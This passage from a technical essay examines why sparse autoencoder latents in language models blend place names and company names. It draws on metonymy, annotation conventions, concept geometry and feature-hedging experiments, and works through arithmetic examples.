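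These distributions can be hard to interpret. In a 2025 preprint, Fereidouni and colleagues report one latent's activation on a news story about Microsoft and Dell winning an Air Force contract. The activation was within the latent's usual range for business stories but shifted towards its range for science and technology. They read this as a sign that the latent mixes the two topics, but it could equally be a general latent for something that varies by degree, such as how technical a story is.

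### Steering and ablation

Ablation, the reverse of steering, removes a latent's contribution from the activation. In the invented example, the mixed latent fires at 1.4 on "Lisbon" and adds 1 along the place direction and 1 along the company direction. Removing this contribution changes the place strength from 2 to 1 and the company strength from 0 to −1. Removing the general latent's contribution reduces the recognised-name strength from 1.4 to 0 and leaves the place and company strengths unchanged.

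Ablating a mixed latent should therefore make the model less likely to continue the text as though "Lisbon" were either a place or a company. Ablating the general latent should make the model worse at recalling facts, but not at identifying the name's category. Ferrando and colleagues saw something like this when they steered with the unknown-entity latent, which has the opposite effect to the known-entity latent. The attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attended less to it, even for entities whose facts the model could otherwise recall.

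Place continuations and company continuations have to be compared separately with unrelated words, because ablating a mixed latent can leave the gap between them unchanged. Before the ablation, "Lisbon" is 2 units more place than company. Removing the mixed latent's contribution leaves it with a place strength of 1 and a company strength of −1, so the gap is still 2 and a balanced mixture would appear to have no effect. Real models are not this linear, but the problem is likely to arise in practice because researchers often report the difference between two outputs.

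Steering with a mixed latent should make the model more likely to mention share prices after the name of a town, and a mayor after the name of a company. Steering with a general latent should have the same kind of effect on both names, without making the model more likely to treat the town as a company or the company as a town.

No one seems to have done these experiments on places and companies, but Fereidouni and colleagues ablated latents in a task where the model had to predict the type of a named entity. They set the latents most active for one type to zero and measured accuracy on that type and on the others. In the 65k SAE with an L0 of 93, accuracy fell by 55 percentage points on the target type and by an average of 17 points on the others. So latents that are strongly active for one type also matter for other types. These latents could be mixed or general, and the experiment can't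 distinguish the two because it removed a whole group at once.

A gentler intervention did much less damage to accuracy on the other types. Fereidouni and colleagues estimated the probability that a latent's activation came from the target type, then reduced the activation by that proportion instead of setting it to zero. For example, if an activation of 5 had a 75% probability of coming from a place, they would reduce it to 1.25. Accuracy still fell by 54 points on the target type, but by only 3 on the others. This suggests that many of the shared latents fire at different strengths on different types, so the activation of a latent that responds to both places and companies may still help distinguish them.

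Steering can also fail to distinguish latents, because latents that fire on different things can have nearly the same effect. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. In their example, from an SAE trained on the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The latents fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only seven times together. Yet their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the activations changed the model's output in almost the same way. Across the SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents typically had about 1.6 times as many such near-duplicate connections per latent as the average active latent.

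An SAE could split a general name feature into two latents, one that fires on places and another that fires on companies, with both adding the same "name" direction. Each latent would get a clean label, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the SAE had separated the two categories. Checking for this requires comparing the latents' decoder directions as well as the lists of names on which they fire.

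### How far to trust machine-written labels

Researchers usually judge labels, and often whole SAEs, with automatic scores. Mencattini and colleagues tested whether nine such scores behave as a measure of polysemanticity should. Their theory implies that an SAE's latents must be more mixed if it uses fewer of them and also reconstructs more accurately. They therefore compared pairs of SAEs in which one was at least as good as the other on both counts and better on at least one, and checked whether each score was more mixed for the better SAE. A perfect score would order every pair correctly, and a random one would order half of them correctly.

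None of the nine methods clearly passed. AutoInterp, in which a language model explains latents and then tests the explanations, takes the most compute and did worst. On TopK SAEs for Gemma, its scores contradicted the theory in 89% of pairs. Sparse probing, which checks how well a few latents predict a known concept, takes much less compute and contradicted the theory in 35% of pairs, which is still not very good. On ReLU SAEs, almost all the scores went in the wrong direction.

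I would not take the 89% as proof that automatic interpretation measures the opposite of what it should.

The theory describes the least mixing that any SAE could achieve within given limits, but the SAEs being compared may be far from that minimum. Width could also distort the result. At a fixed width, using fewer latents usually makes reconstruction worse, so an SAE that beats another on both sparsity and reconstruction will often be wider. A wider SAE may also mix concepts less, in which case a sound score would fail the test. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is a necessary condition derived from a simplified model, and they present the results as evidence of misalignment, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

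Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a high automatic score as evidence that a latent has one meaning. These scores mostly measure how well a label predicts when a latent fires, and an accurate label for a mixture can predict that well. The labeller may also hide a mixture by finding a phrase that covers everything. The best candidate on Neuronpedia is labelled "Names and identifiers related to locations and organizations". A language model that had to summarise an arbitrary mixture of places and organisations in a short phrase might write the same label, even though it sounds like a description of one property.

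A label like this is more useful when we use it to make predictions. If the latent tracks names in general, it should also fire on the names of footballers and films. If it combines places with organisations, it should not fire on most of those names, but it should still fire on unfamiliar towns and firms. We would learn more about the latent by running a few hundred such names through the SAE than by generating another automatic label.

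## What do place names and company names have in common?

A latent could fire on both places and companies without any fault in the SAE, because the names themselves overlap and so do the language model's representations of them. There are at least five possible sources of overlap, and each makes a prediction that a test could refute:

| Source of overlap | Example | Result that would count against it |
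|---|---|---|
| Metonymy | "Germany withdrew from the talks", where the country stands for its government | A latent for organisations fires just as strongly on "Germany" in "I live in Germany" |
| Borrowed name | Zurich, a Swiss city and an insurer | The latent fires as often on companies that share no name with a place, such as Pfizer |
| Unfinished name | "Boston" before "Consulting Group" | The latent also fires on "Group" |
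| Similar contexts | "Canada announced" and "Siemens announced" | The latent ignores "minister" in "the minister announced" |
| Shared component | Canada and Siemens are both named entities | The latent ignores the names of people and films |

Several of these could contribute to the same latent, so ruling out one of them says little about the rest.

### One name for two things

Metonymy means using the name of one thing for a related thing. In "Boston lost to Baltimore", the city names stand for the cities' sports teams. *Exploring Metaphorical Senses and Word Representations for Identifying Metonyms* (Zhang and Gelernter, 2015) gives this example and cites a corpus of German newspapers in which 17% of location names were metonymic. The share was about 20% in the data for SemEval 2007, a competition for language-processing systems. *Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution* (Li,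 Vasardani and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 13% to 20% from earlier work.

These rates are approximate because people often disagree about individual cases. The SemEval annotators disagreed on about 15% of the location names. The organisers removed the disputed cases, but Zhang and Gelernter still disagreed with about 8% of the remaining labels. If all those labels were wrong in the same direction, the true share of metonyms could be as low as 12% or as high as 28%.

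Metonymy also explains less about companies than these figures suggest. All the SemEval locations that Zhang and Gelernter used are countries. A country's name can stand for its government, people or team, or for an event, as "Vietnam" does for the war, but rarely for a company. So metonymy better explains a latent that fires on places and organisations in general, as the label of latent 1652 describes, than one that fires on places and companies.

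Company names more often shift the other way and refer to the company's premises, as in "meet me at Starbucks". Li and colleagues count 721 metonymic uses among 1,932 organisation names in the SemEval data, or 37%. That figure includes every kind of metonymy, so the share of names that refer to premises must be lower.

Borrowed names work differently because the place and the company are separate things. A reader can understand "I insured the car with Zurich" without thinking of the Swiss city. Borrowed names are common enough to distort the results of a test that doesn't account for them. Even Toyota, which seems to be only a company name, is also the name of a Japanese city that renamed itself after the carmaker. Datasets don't always separate borrowed names from metonymy. WiMCor, a collection of 206,000 examples from Wikipedia, labels "Delft" as a metonym when it refers to Delft University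 of Technology.

By 2020, language models could usually tell literal place names from metonymic ones. Li and colleagues trained the larger version of BERT, which Google released in 2018, on several datasets of labelled sentences. On ReLocaR, where about half the place names are metonymic, BERT got 91.3% right. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when they replaced the place name with an X, so the surrounding words must contain most of the information. On SemEval, the same change raised accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%, but answering "literal" every time would have scored about 80%.

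However, BERT uses the words on both sides of a name. The models that researchers usually study with SAEs read from left to right, so they process "Germany" in "Germany withdrew from the talks" without any information from the verb. A latent might fire on both readings of the name because the words that show which one is right come later.

### Where annotators draw the line

Whether a latent looks mixed also depends on how people label the names. The hardest cases are countries that act as agents. In "Moscow opposed the sanctions", the SemEval rules count "Moscow" as a literal place name, while the ReLocaR rules count it as a metonym, on the grounds that a government is more like an organisation than a place.

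Paccosi and Palmero Aprosio (2021) agree with ReLocaR in *KIND*, a collection of Italian texts with labels for people, places and organisations. Its rules label a place name as an organisation whenever the place performs an action, as in "Germany withdrew from negotiations". Amalvy and Labatut (2024) do much the same for novels in *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties*. They label "England" as an organisation in a line from *Harry Potter* about someone who "could have played for England", and choose "organisation" whenever the context leaves the type unclear.

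The rules can also assign a company and its shops to different entity types. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) puts companies and brands under "organisation", but "public or commercial places" under "location". KIND likewise treats a shop, bar or restaurant with a proper name as a location. Under either set of rules, a latent that fires on both Starbucks the company and Starbucks the café would appear to respond to two types of entity.

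Annotators can apply a single set of rules very consistently. Two linguists who labelled the same 15 news articles for KIND reached a kappa of 0.952, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Inconsistencies arise when annotators follow different rules. KIND includes the writings of two Italian politicians, Alcide De Gasperi and Aldo Moro, but the Moro texts come from a project that labelled every place name as a location, even when it stood for an organisation.

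Paccosi and Palmero Aprosio trained one BERT system on De Gasperi's texts and another on Moro's, then tested both on Moro's. The Moro system found 97% of the locations, compared with 54% for the De Gasperi system. The De Gasperi system's organisation labels were right 53% of the time, compared with 86% for the Moro system's. Their scores on people were closer, at 0.92 and 0.97 out of 1, so the different rules for places probably account for most of the gap.

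The choice between KIND's and Moro's rules could also affect how researchers score an SAE. Suppose a latent fires on "Siemens", and on "Germany" only when the text describes the country as doing something. The latent would appear to represent only organisations under KIND's rules, but both organisations and places under Moro's.

### Names the model has not finished reading

The left-to-right limit also applies within a name. If the preceding text is the same, the model's activation at "Boston" is identical whether the next words are "Consulting Group" or "Harbour", so a latent that fires on "Boston" in one case must also fire in the other. Unfinished names are the only source of overlap in the table that is certain to occur in a left-to-right model, but they explain firing only on the early tokens of a name.

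Most names are split into several tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that in a large set of names of places and historical figures, 97% took more than one token and the median was three, using the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open models. Before the first attention layer, the activation at the last token represents only the final piece of the name, so the model has to use attention to bring in the earlier pieces.

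It is less clear at which layer a model distinguishes places from companies. No one seems to have published a layer-by-layer test of this, and the evidence on related questions points to different depths:

- *ToMMeR* (2025), a method that detects mentions of entities from a model's early layers, cites recent work that also found information about entities in early layers. It also cites older studies that found such information mostly in intermediate layers.
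- *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) lists neurons tied to single places, including Canada in layer 2, Boston in layer 3 and Dublin in layer 4.
- *World Properties without World Models* tested how well numerical properties of places could be read from two models at layers between 0 and 32. For both models, layer 24 did best on the data used to choose a layer.

These results can all be true. A model may recognise early that a token belongs to a name, identify famous places soon afterwards, and retrieve detailed facts about them only later. The distinction between places and companies could become readable at any point in this process, perhaps earlier for famous names than for obscure ones.

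A probe (a simple classifier) could find the layer where a model distinguishes places from organisations. *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024) describes one that averages the activations over each word's tokens and predicts whether the word belongs to a person, a location, an organisation or something else. It uses CoNLL-2003, a standard set of labelled news text. Someone could train this probe at every layer and compare its accuracy on places and organisations. But the correct label for "Boston" in "Boston Consulting Group" is "organisation", and a left-to-right model has no access to the later words when it processes "Boston". The last word of each name would therefore need to be scored separately, or the results would understate the probe's accuracy.

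### A shared "named entity" component

Even if a name is complete and unambiguous, the model's directions for "place" and "company" may share a part that represents "named entity". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, make this idea precise with a geometry of broad and narrow concepts. In their account, adding the "animal" vector to the model's final activation should make the next word more likely to be an animal, without changing the relative odds of a mammal and a bird. Similarly, adding an "entity" vector should make a name more likely without favouring places over companies.

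This requirement has a geometric consequence. The model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation with that word's own vector. If the entity vector had a larger dot product with "Canada" than with "Siemens", adding it would shift the odds towards Canada. It must therefore have the same dot product with both words, which means that it is perpendicular to the difference between them. Park and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which for places and companies gives:

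p = e + u

c = e + v

Here p, c and e are the vectors for place, company and entity. The vector u is what distinguishes places from entities in general, v does the same for companies, and both are perpendicular to e. The cosine between "place" and "company" is then:

cos(p, c) = (|e|² + u·v) / (|p||c|)

If e, u and v all have length 1, the cosine depends only on the angle between u and v:

| Angle between u and v | Cosine between place and company |
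|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 |
| 120° | 0.25 |
| 180° | 0 |

In the last row, the distinguishing parts point in exactly opposite directions, but "place" and "company" are perpendicular rather than opposite because they share e. A latent pointing along e would fire equally on both.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B with 593 noun concepts from WordNet. They estimated a vector for each concept from some of its words and projected other words onto it. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for all others. The concept's held-out words scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors. In conference slides on the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) also compare the cosines between concept vectors with the concepts' distances in WordNet, and report that the cosines capture these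 relations.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a serious objection to part of this evidence. Park and colleagues rescale the word vectors to vary equally in every direction before measuring any angles, and the post argues that this step makes almost everything look perpendicular. Using the same code, the post finds similar geometry for joy and sadness, for nonsense categories made of random objects, and for random word vectors from an untrained model. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, like Gemma's, two random directions are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.02 in size.

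Finding right angles is therefore weak evidence that a model organises concepts in a hierarchy. The test on held-out words is more convincing, since rescaling alone shouldn't make unseen animal words line up with a vector estimated from other animal words. But it shows only that the model represents "animal" consistently, which isn't enough to establish the full geometry. The theory also covers only the model's final layer and output vocabulary. The candidate latent 1652 comes from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, so the equations above are at best an analogy for what happens there.

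The shared component may also come from similar contexts. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart observe that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy appear near each other more often. In their fitted curve, co-occurrence falls by about 71% with each step through the hierarchy. They show that word vectors learned from such statistics should first separate broad groups, such as animals and plants, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They find this order in both Gemma 2B and word2vec, a much simpler method for learning word vectors.

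If names follow the same pattern, a model would distinguish names from other words more strongly than it distinguishes places from companies. Similar contexts would then explain why the shared component exists, so the two explanations would not compete. The tests in the table could still show whether a latent responds to the next word or to a name as such, but not why the model learned that feature.

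How much the two directions share also depends partly on how we divide the activation into features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that the directions are not unique when one feature is always active alongside another. For example, suppose the activation at "Lisbon" is 2e + u. This could be an entity feature with strength 1 and direction e, plus a place feature with strength 1 and direction e + u. It could equally be an entity feature with strength 2 and direction e, plus a place feature with strength 1 and direction u.

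In both descriptions, the same features are active on the same names and add up to the same vector. But if the company feature follows the same convention as the place feature, and e, u and v are equal in length and perpendicular to one another, the cosine between "place" and "company" is 0.5 in the first description and 0 in the second. A cosine between two such features means little unless we know whether their directions include the shared part.

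### Would the model place the two close together or opposite each other?

Toy models of superposition seem to suggest that place and company features should point in opposite directions rather than share one, because a name usually refers to either a place or a company. Elhage and colleagues found that features that often occur together tend to take perpendicular directions, though they sometimes merge into one. Features that rarely occur together tend to point away from each other when dimensions are scarce, ideally in exactly opposite directions. This does little harm in the toy network, because a place then gives the company feature a negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero.

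If the directions for place names and company names were exactly opposed, a single latent would be unlikely to fire on both. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined SAEs trained on a toy model with pairs of features that pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosines of about −0.9999). In one pair, the same latent matched both features' directions almost perfectly, apart from the sign, but it fired on every sample of one feature and none of the other.

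But these toy models have no hierarchy, and adding one makes the two accounts compatible. "Entity" is always present when "place" is, so their directions should be roughly perpendicular. "Place" and "company" rarely occur together, so the parts that distinguish them should point apart. This is the same arrangement as e, u and v above, with u and v opposed. If v is exactly −u, the cosine between the full directions is:

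cos(p, c) = (|e|² − |u|²) / (|e|² + |u|²)

The sign of the cosine depends on how long the shared part, e, is relative to u. The cosine is about 0.38 when e is 1.5 times as long as u, so the directions are fairly close, but it falls to −0.6 when e is half as long as u, so they are opposed.

The distinguishing parts of "place" and "company" are unlikely to be completely opposite in a real model, because places and companies are only two of many types of entity, and three or more directions can't all be opposite one another. If the distinguishing parts of k types are spread as evenly as possible, every pair has a cosine of −1/(k − 1), or about −0.33 for four types. This is close to the average of −0.30 for WordNet concepts from the first section, although that may be a coincidence. If that section's rough estimate of 0.37 also holds for names, the full directions for "place" and "company" are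 moderately close, while their distinguishing parts point somewhat apart.

Places and companies may also occur together more than the toy models assume. When processing "Siemens", a model may represent that the company is German, and it may do so with some of the same directions it uses for Germany. A latent for things connected with Germany could then fire on Munich, Siemens and Angela Merkel. Its top examples might include both cities and companies, but they would all be connected with the same country.

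## Why does a dictionary with too few latents merge the two?

If an SAE has only one latent available for names, it will tend to blend places and companies, because a blend reconstructs the two kinds of name better on average than a latent devoted to either. With one latent, the blend is the best solution to the training objective, so longer training won't undo it. This happens only if the two categories have something in common, and in the simplest experiments the blend goes away when the dictionary gets a second latent.

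### One latent for two kinds of name

An invented example, worked out by arithmetic rather than measured in an experiment, shows where the advantage comes from. As in the previous section, e is the component that all named entities share, u is what distinguishes places, and v is what distinguishes companies. All three have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Every place name has the activation e + u, every company name has the activation e + v, and the two are equally common. The SAE has no offsets and only one latent, which can add any multiple of a unit vector d to the copy.

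The best multiple for an activation x is the dot product d·x, which leaves a squared error of

|x|² − (d·x)²

Both activations have a squared length of 2. A latent pointing along e + u copies "Lisbon" perfectly. On "Siemens" its dot product is 1/√2, so it recovers 0.5 of the 2 and leaves an error of 1.5. Other directions divide the error differently:

| Direction of the latent | Error on a place | Error on a company | Average |
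|---|---|---|---|
| u, what distinguishes places | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| e, the shared component | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| e + u, the full place activation | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2e + u + v, the blend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The blend reconstructs the two names better than any other single direction. It fires at 1.22 on both and gives both the same reconstruction, e + ½u + ½v, so "Lisbon" and "Siemens" each come out half place and half company. The blend still does better under a sparsity penalty of ordinary strength. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.1, as in the first section's example, adds 0.12 to the blend's average loss and 0.11 to that of the latent along e + u.

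This latent is harder to classify than the mixed and general latents described earlier because it responds to names in general, but more strongly to places and companies. It would fire on "LeBron James" too, at 0.82, because a person's name also contains e.

Leaving out the offsets changes the result. If the SAE could add a fixed vector to every copy, it could set that vector to e + v and use its one latent to add u − v on places, which would reconstruct both names perfectly. This would work poorly in a real SAE because most tokens are not names. The fixed vector would add an error of about 2 to each of those tokens unless other latents cancelled it.

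### Which categories stay merged longest

The same reasoning gives a formula for any two equally common activations. If both have squared length N and the cosine between them is s, the best shared latent points halfway between them. Its average error is

N(1 − s) / 2

A latent devoted to one of the two leaves N(1 − s²)/2, which is larger whenever s is between 0 and 1. With N at 2, as in the example, the errors are:

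| Cosine between the two | Devoted latent | Blended latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The cosine of 0.37 between "place" and "company" is a rough estimate from the first section. If it is about right, the two are similar enough for a blended latent to do better than one that fires on only one category. If the cosine were negative, the single-category latent would do better.

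Adding a second latent would remove the blended latent's error on each name. The average reduction per token of text is that error multiplied by the share of tokens that belong to either category. With N at 2, if places and companies made up 2% of tokens and had a cosine of 0.37, a second latent would reduce the error by 0.0126 per token. For a pair of categories that made up 0.02% of tokens and had a cosine of 0.9, the reduction would be 0.00002 per token, or 630 times smaller.

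An SAE with a limited number of latents minimizes its loss by using them for the distinctions that reduce it most, so rare and similar categories should stay merged longest as the dictionary grows. Places and companies as broad categories are neither very rare nor extremely similar, so they should separate fairly early. Small groups, such as minor towns and the local businesses named after them, could stay merged in much larger dictionaries. The rarely active Gemma latent whose labels cover Chick-fil-A and Flensburg would fit this pattern, although nobody has shown that it is a mixture.

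In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result about SAEs that process both images and text. They assume that features are independent and very rarely active, and that the SAE uses one latent at a time. If there are fewer latents than directions, the best dictionary groups the directions and gives each group one latent, pointed in the direction that best reconstructs the group. Directions of similar strength tend to share a group if the angle between them is small, even if they represent different concepts. When two directions share a latent, the error has the same form as the formula above.

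They also trained SAEs on synthetic data in which each concept had one direction for images and another for text. When the two directions were close but not identical, a shared SAE tended to merge them into one and reconstructed the data less accurately. Two separate SAEs with half as many latents each avoided this, because each set of directions had its own latents. Places and companies are different concepts rather than two versions of the same one, but the theorem depends only on the directions and their strengths.

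Lee and colleagues point out that a dictionary is effectively smaller than its nominal width when some of its latents never fire. The place-name SAE of De Sabbata and colleagues is an extreme case, because hardly any of its latents fired.

A blend leans toward the more common category because the best direction is the one with the largest average value of (d·x)². If 80% of the names in the example are places and 20% are companies, that direction has a cosine of 0.99 with the place activation and 0.60 with the company activation. Its average error is 0.28, compared with 0.30 for a pure place latent, so blending reduces the error only slightly.

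Such a lopsided blend would also be hard to distinguish from a pure place latent. The blend fires at 1.40 on places and 0.85 on companies, while the pure place latent fires at 1.41 and 0.71. The pure place latent responds to companies only because of e.

### Why sparsity favours one latent per category

With two latents, the SAE in the example can reconstruct every name perfectly in more than one way. It can give each category its own latent, so that one detects u and adds e + u, and the other detects v and adds e + v. Or one latent can fire on every name and add e + v, while the other fires only on places and corrects the result by adding u − v. For "Lisbon", the two outputs sum to (e + v) + (u − v) = e + u.

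Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, but separate latents are sparser. With one latent per category, exactly one latent fires on each name. With the correcting latent, two fire on places and one on companies, for an average of 1.5. The L1 penalty is also lower with separate latents. If every decoder direction has length 1, the activations on a name add up to an average of 1.41 with separate latents and 2.12 with the correcting latent.

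In the solution with a correcting latent, the broad latent fires equally on places and companies and would probably get a label that mentions both, even though the dictionary has room to separate them. A latent that covers both categories therefore does not prove that the dictionary is too small. The sparsity pressure may have been too weak to rule out this less sparse solution.

The sparsest dictionary generally gives a latent to each combination of features that often occurs. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes a proof of this for two features, a parent and a child that never appears without it. The best dictionary has one latent for the parent alone and one for the parent and child together, but none for the child alone, because the child never occurs alone. Similarly, a latent for places points along e + u rather than u.

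### Experiments with a single latent

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, gave this kind of mixing its name and tested when it occurs. They trained a one-latent SAE on synthetic activations in 50 dimensions, made from two perpendicular features of length 1. The main feature, f₁, was active 25% of the time. They varied how often the other feature, f₂, was active with f₁ and without it:

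| Relation between the features | f₂ active when f₁ is active | f₂ active when f₁ is not | What the latent learned | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | f₁ only | – |
| Hierarchical (f₂ only with f₁) | 20% | 0% | f₁ plus some of f₂ | mixing remains |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some of f₂ | mixing disappears |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some of f₂ | mixing remains |

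In the hierarchical case, the latent's cosine with f₂ was about a quarter of its cosine with f₁, in both the encoder and the decoder. Choosing the direction with the largest average (d·x)², as in the 80/20 example, gives a ratio of 0.24 for these probabilities. So the simple calculation predicts the result of training, at least in this small case.

The L1 penalty helps only if mixing makes the latent fire more often. In the hierarchical case it doesn't, since f₂ never appears without f₁. A negative component doesn't cause extra firing either, so the penalty has no effect in the anti-correlated case. In the positively correlated case, f₂ appears alone on 7.5% of samples, and a latent that included f₂ could fire on those too. The latent was mixed at an L1 weight of 0.001 and clean at 0.1. Chanin and colleagues add that the penalty works here only if the correlation is weak enough.

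These SAEs also learned an offset, which helps explain the signs. In the independent case, the offset pointed along f₂ with a length of 0.2, the average amount of f₂ in the data. When the features were anti-correlated, an offset suited to samples without f₁ would contain too much f₂ for samples with f₁. The latent can correct for this by subtracting some f₂ whenever it fires.

To check that reconstruction error was responsible, Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for every direction between f₁ and f₂ in a hierarchical case. A mixture had the lowest loss when f₁ appeared alone on 30% of samples and with f₂ on 10%, and also when they swapped the two percentages. An L1 weight of 0.1 didn't move the minimum in either case. By the calculation above, the best latent mixes the features more evenly when f₂ accompanies f₁ more often. Its cosines with f₁ and f₂ are 0.96 and 0.29 for the original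 percentages, and 0.76 and 0.65 for the swapped ones.

When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two latents, it recovered both features perfectly in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases, even with the low L1 weight that had allowed mixing before. This is good evidence that the shortage of latents caused the mixing. Two features in 50 dimensions are far simpler than a language model's activations, but they also report signs of hedging in SAEs trained on language models, especially narrow SAEs. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), lists the paper as a preprint without peer review.

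### Why the two categories don't repel each other

These experiments seem at first to predict the wrong result for places and companies. A token is rarely both, so the two features are anti-correlated, and a latent for places should acquire a negative company component, which would make it fire less on "Siemens". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern in a toy model with five features, where setting L0 too low caused the mixing. As they varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5, the sign of the mixing matched the sign of the correlation, and uncorrelated features didn't mix.

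A latent that tracks the shared component e gains a lot by including some of u and v. Suppose that 2% of tokens are names, half of them places and half companies. Across all tokens, u and v each have a correlation of about 0.70 with e. Their correlation with each other is only about −0.01, because most tokens contain neither, so the fact that they exclude each other has little effect.

So places and companies belong with the hierarchical case, not the anti-correlated one, because the distinguishing parts u and v appear only when e does. A latent that tracks e already fires on every name, so including u and v doesn't make it fire on any more tokens. Raising the L1 penalty should therefore do little to stop the mixing, as in the parent-and-child experiment.

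Without the shared part e, merging would have no advantage. If a place name were simply u and a company name simply v, a blended latent and a latent for places alone would both leave an average error of 0.5. Any sparsity penalty would then favour the latent for places, because it fires on only half of the names. A lack of latents would therefore not be enough to explain a latent that combined the place and company directions without any shared part.

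### The cost of avoiding mixtures

Chanin and colleagues treat hedging as a failure of the SAE, but Mencattini and colleagues argue that a short and accurate description requires mixing. They compare an SAE to a sender who transmits a list of active latents to a receiver, who rebuilds the activation. The average number of active latents is the rate, and the squared error is the distortion. They add a third quantity, the polysemanticity measure from the first section, where 0 means no mixing.

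Their main theorem concerns the lowest rate that any SAE can achieve for a given error and a given limit on polysemanticity. A stricter limit can never reduce that rate, because it only rules out SAEs. The same holds for the lowest error at a given rate. The argument needs no assumptions about the data, but it doesn't establish how much the rate or error increases, and the increase may be zero.

To put a number on the cost, they assume that the concepts have perpendicular directions, that the SAE has no offsets, and that latents add only whole concepts. If no latent mixes concepts, and none fires for a concept that is absent, the rate and the distortion must add up to the average number of concepts per token. The worked example has two concepts per name, e and either u or v, so the sum must be 2. These are the figures for several dictionaries:

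| Latents in the dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity if the concepts are e, u and v | Polysemanticity if the concepts are "place" and "company" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2e + u + v | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| e + u and e + v | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| e, u and v | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the concepts are e, u and v, a dictionary without mixed latents needs two latents per name to do what a dictionary with them does with one. Mencattini and colleagues call that extra latent the rate tax. Similarly, when only one latent is available, accepting some mixing in a blended latent halves the error.

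But the last two columns rank the dictionaries in opposite orders. A latent that fires only on places is more polysemantic than the blend by the measure that fits the theory's assumption of perpendicular concepts, because it combines "named entity" with what distinguishes places. The same latent is monosemantic by the other measure, which is the relevant one for telling places from companies. The theory explains why SAEs combine features that occur together, but it doesn't imply that separate latents for places and companies are wasteful. In this example, a second latent separates the categories and removes the error without increasing the rate.

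A wider dictionary can separate the categories "place" and "company" without raising the rate or distortion per token. These categories are therefore an exception to the argument by Mencattini and colleagues that reducing polysemanticity without raising either one requires different training data, not a different architecture. Their argument may still hold for concepts like e, u and v in a dictionary of fixed width.

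They tested the tradeoff on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, using TopK SAEs with k from 1 to 8 and a penalty on mixing. Less mixing came with more active latents or a larger error, as the theorem predicts. Twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the pattern doesn't require the concepts to be perpendicular. In a smaller test with four concepts, an SAE with three latents began training with nearly clean latents for three of the concepts. Training then rotated those latents into mixtures as the error fell.

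### Correlation or co-occurrence?

Mencattini and colleagues also disagree with Chanin and colleagues about the cause. They say that what matters is how often concepts occur together, not whether they are correlated. In their smallest case, an SAE has two latents for three concepts, A, B and C. It can drop A and keep clean latents for B and C. Or it can replace the latent for B with one that adds A and B together, and fires only when both are present. If at most two latents can be active at once, the mixed latent gives a lower error when

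P(A and B) > P(B without A)

The mixed latent recovers A whenever the two occur together, but it misses B whenever B occurs without A. Mixing therefore helps only if A is present in more than half of the cases where B occurs. Independent concepts can meet this condition, but if they are all equally common, each must be active more than 50% of the time, far more often than the sparse features that SAEs are meant to find.

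The condition can also fail when the correlation is strong. Suppose B appears on 1% of tokens, and A appears on 40% of those tokens and nowhere else. The correlation between A and B is then about 0.63, but the theory predicts no merging. Chanin and colleagues saw mixing in their hierarchical case when f₂ accompanied f₁ only 20% of the time.

The assumption that latents add only whole concepts probably explains most of this difference. A trained latent can add a small amount of a concept, so mixing can begin well below 50%. In the worked example, the assumption even removes the advantage of blending. A single latent leaves an average error of 1 whether it adds e, e + u or e + u + v to every name. The blend has a lower error of 0.5 because it adds half of u and half of v, which is impossible under the theory.

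Offsets also affect whether a latent mixes features. Without them, the best single latent for the independent features of Chanin and colleagues would have cosines of 0.85 with f₁ and 0.53 with f₂, because the two sometimes occur together by chance. With an offset to absorb the average amount of f₂, their trained latent didn't mix the features at all. So co-occurrence predicts mixing in SAEs without offsets, while correlation predicts it better in SAEs with them. Real SAEs usually have offsets, but the choice of measure makes little difference for places and companies, because by either one each category is strongly linked to the shared component and almost unlinked to the other category.

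### Trained autoencoders may not reach the optimum

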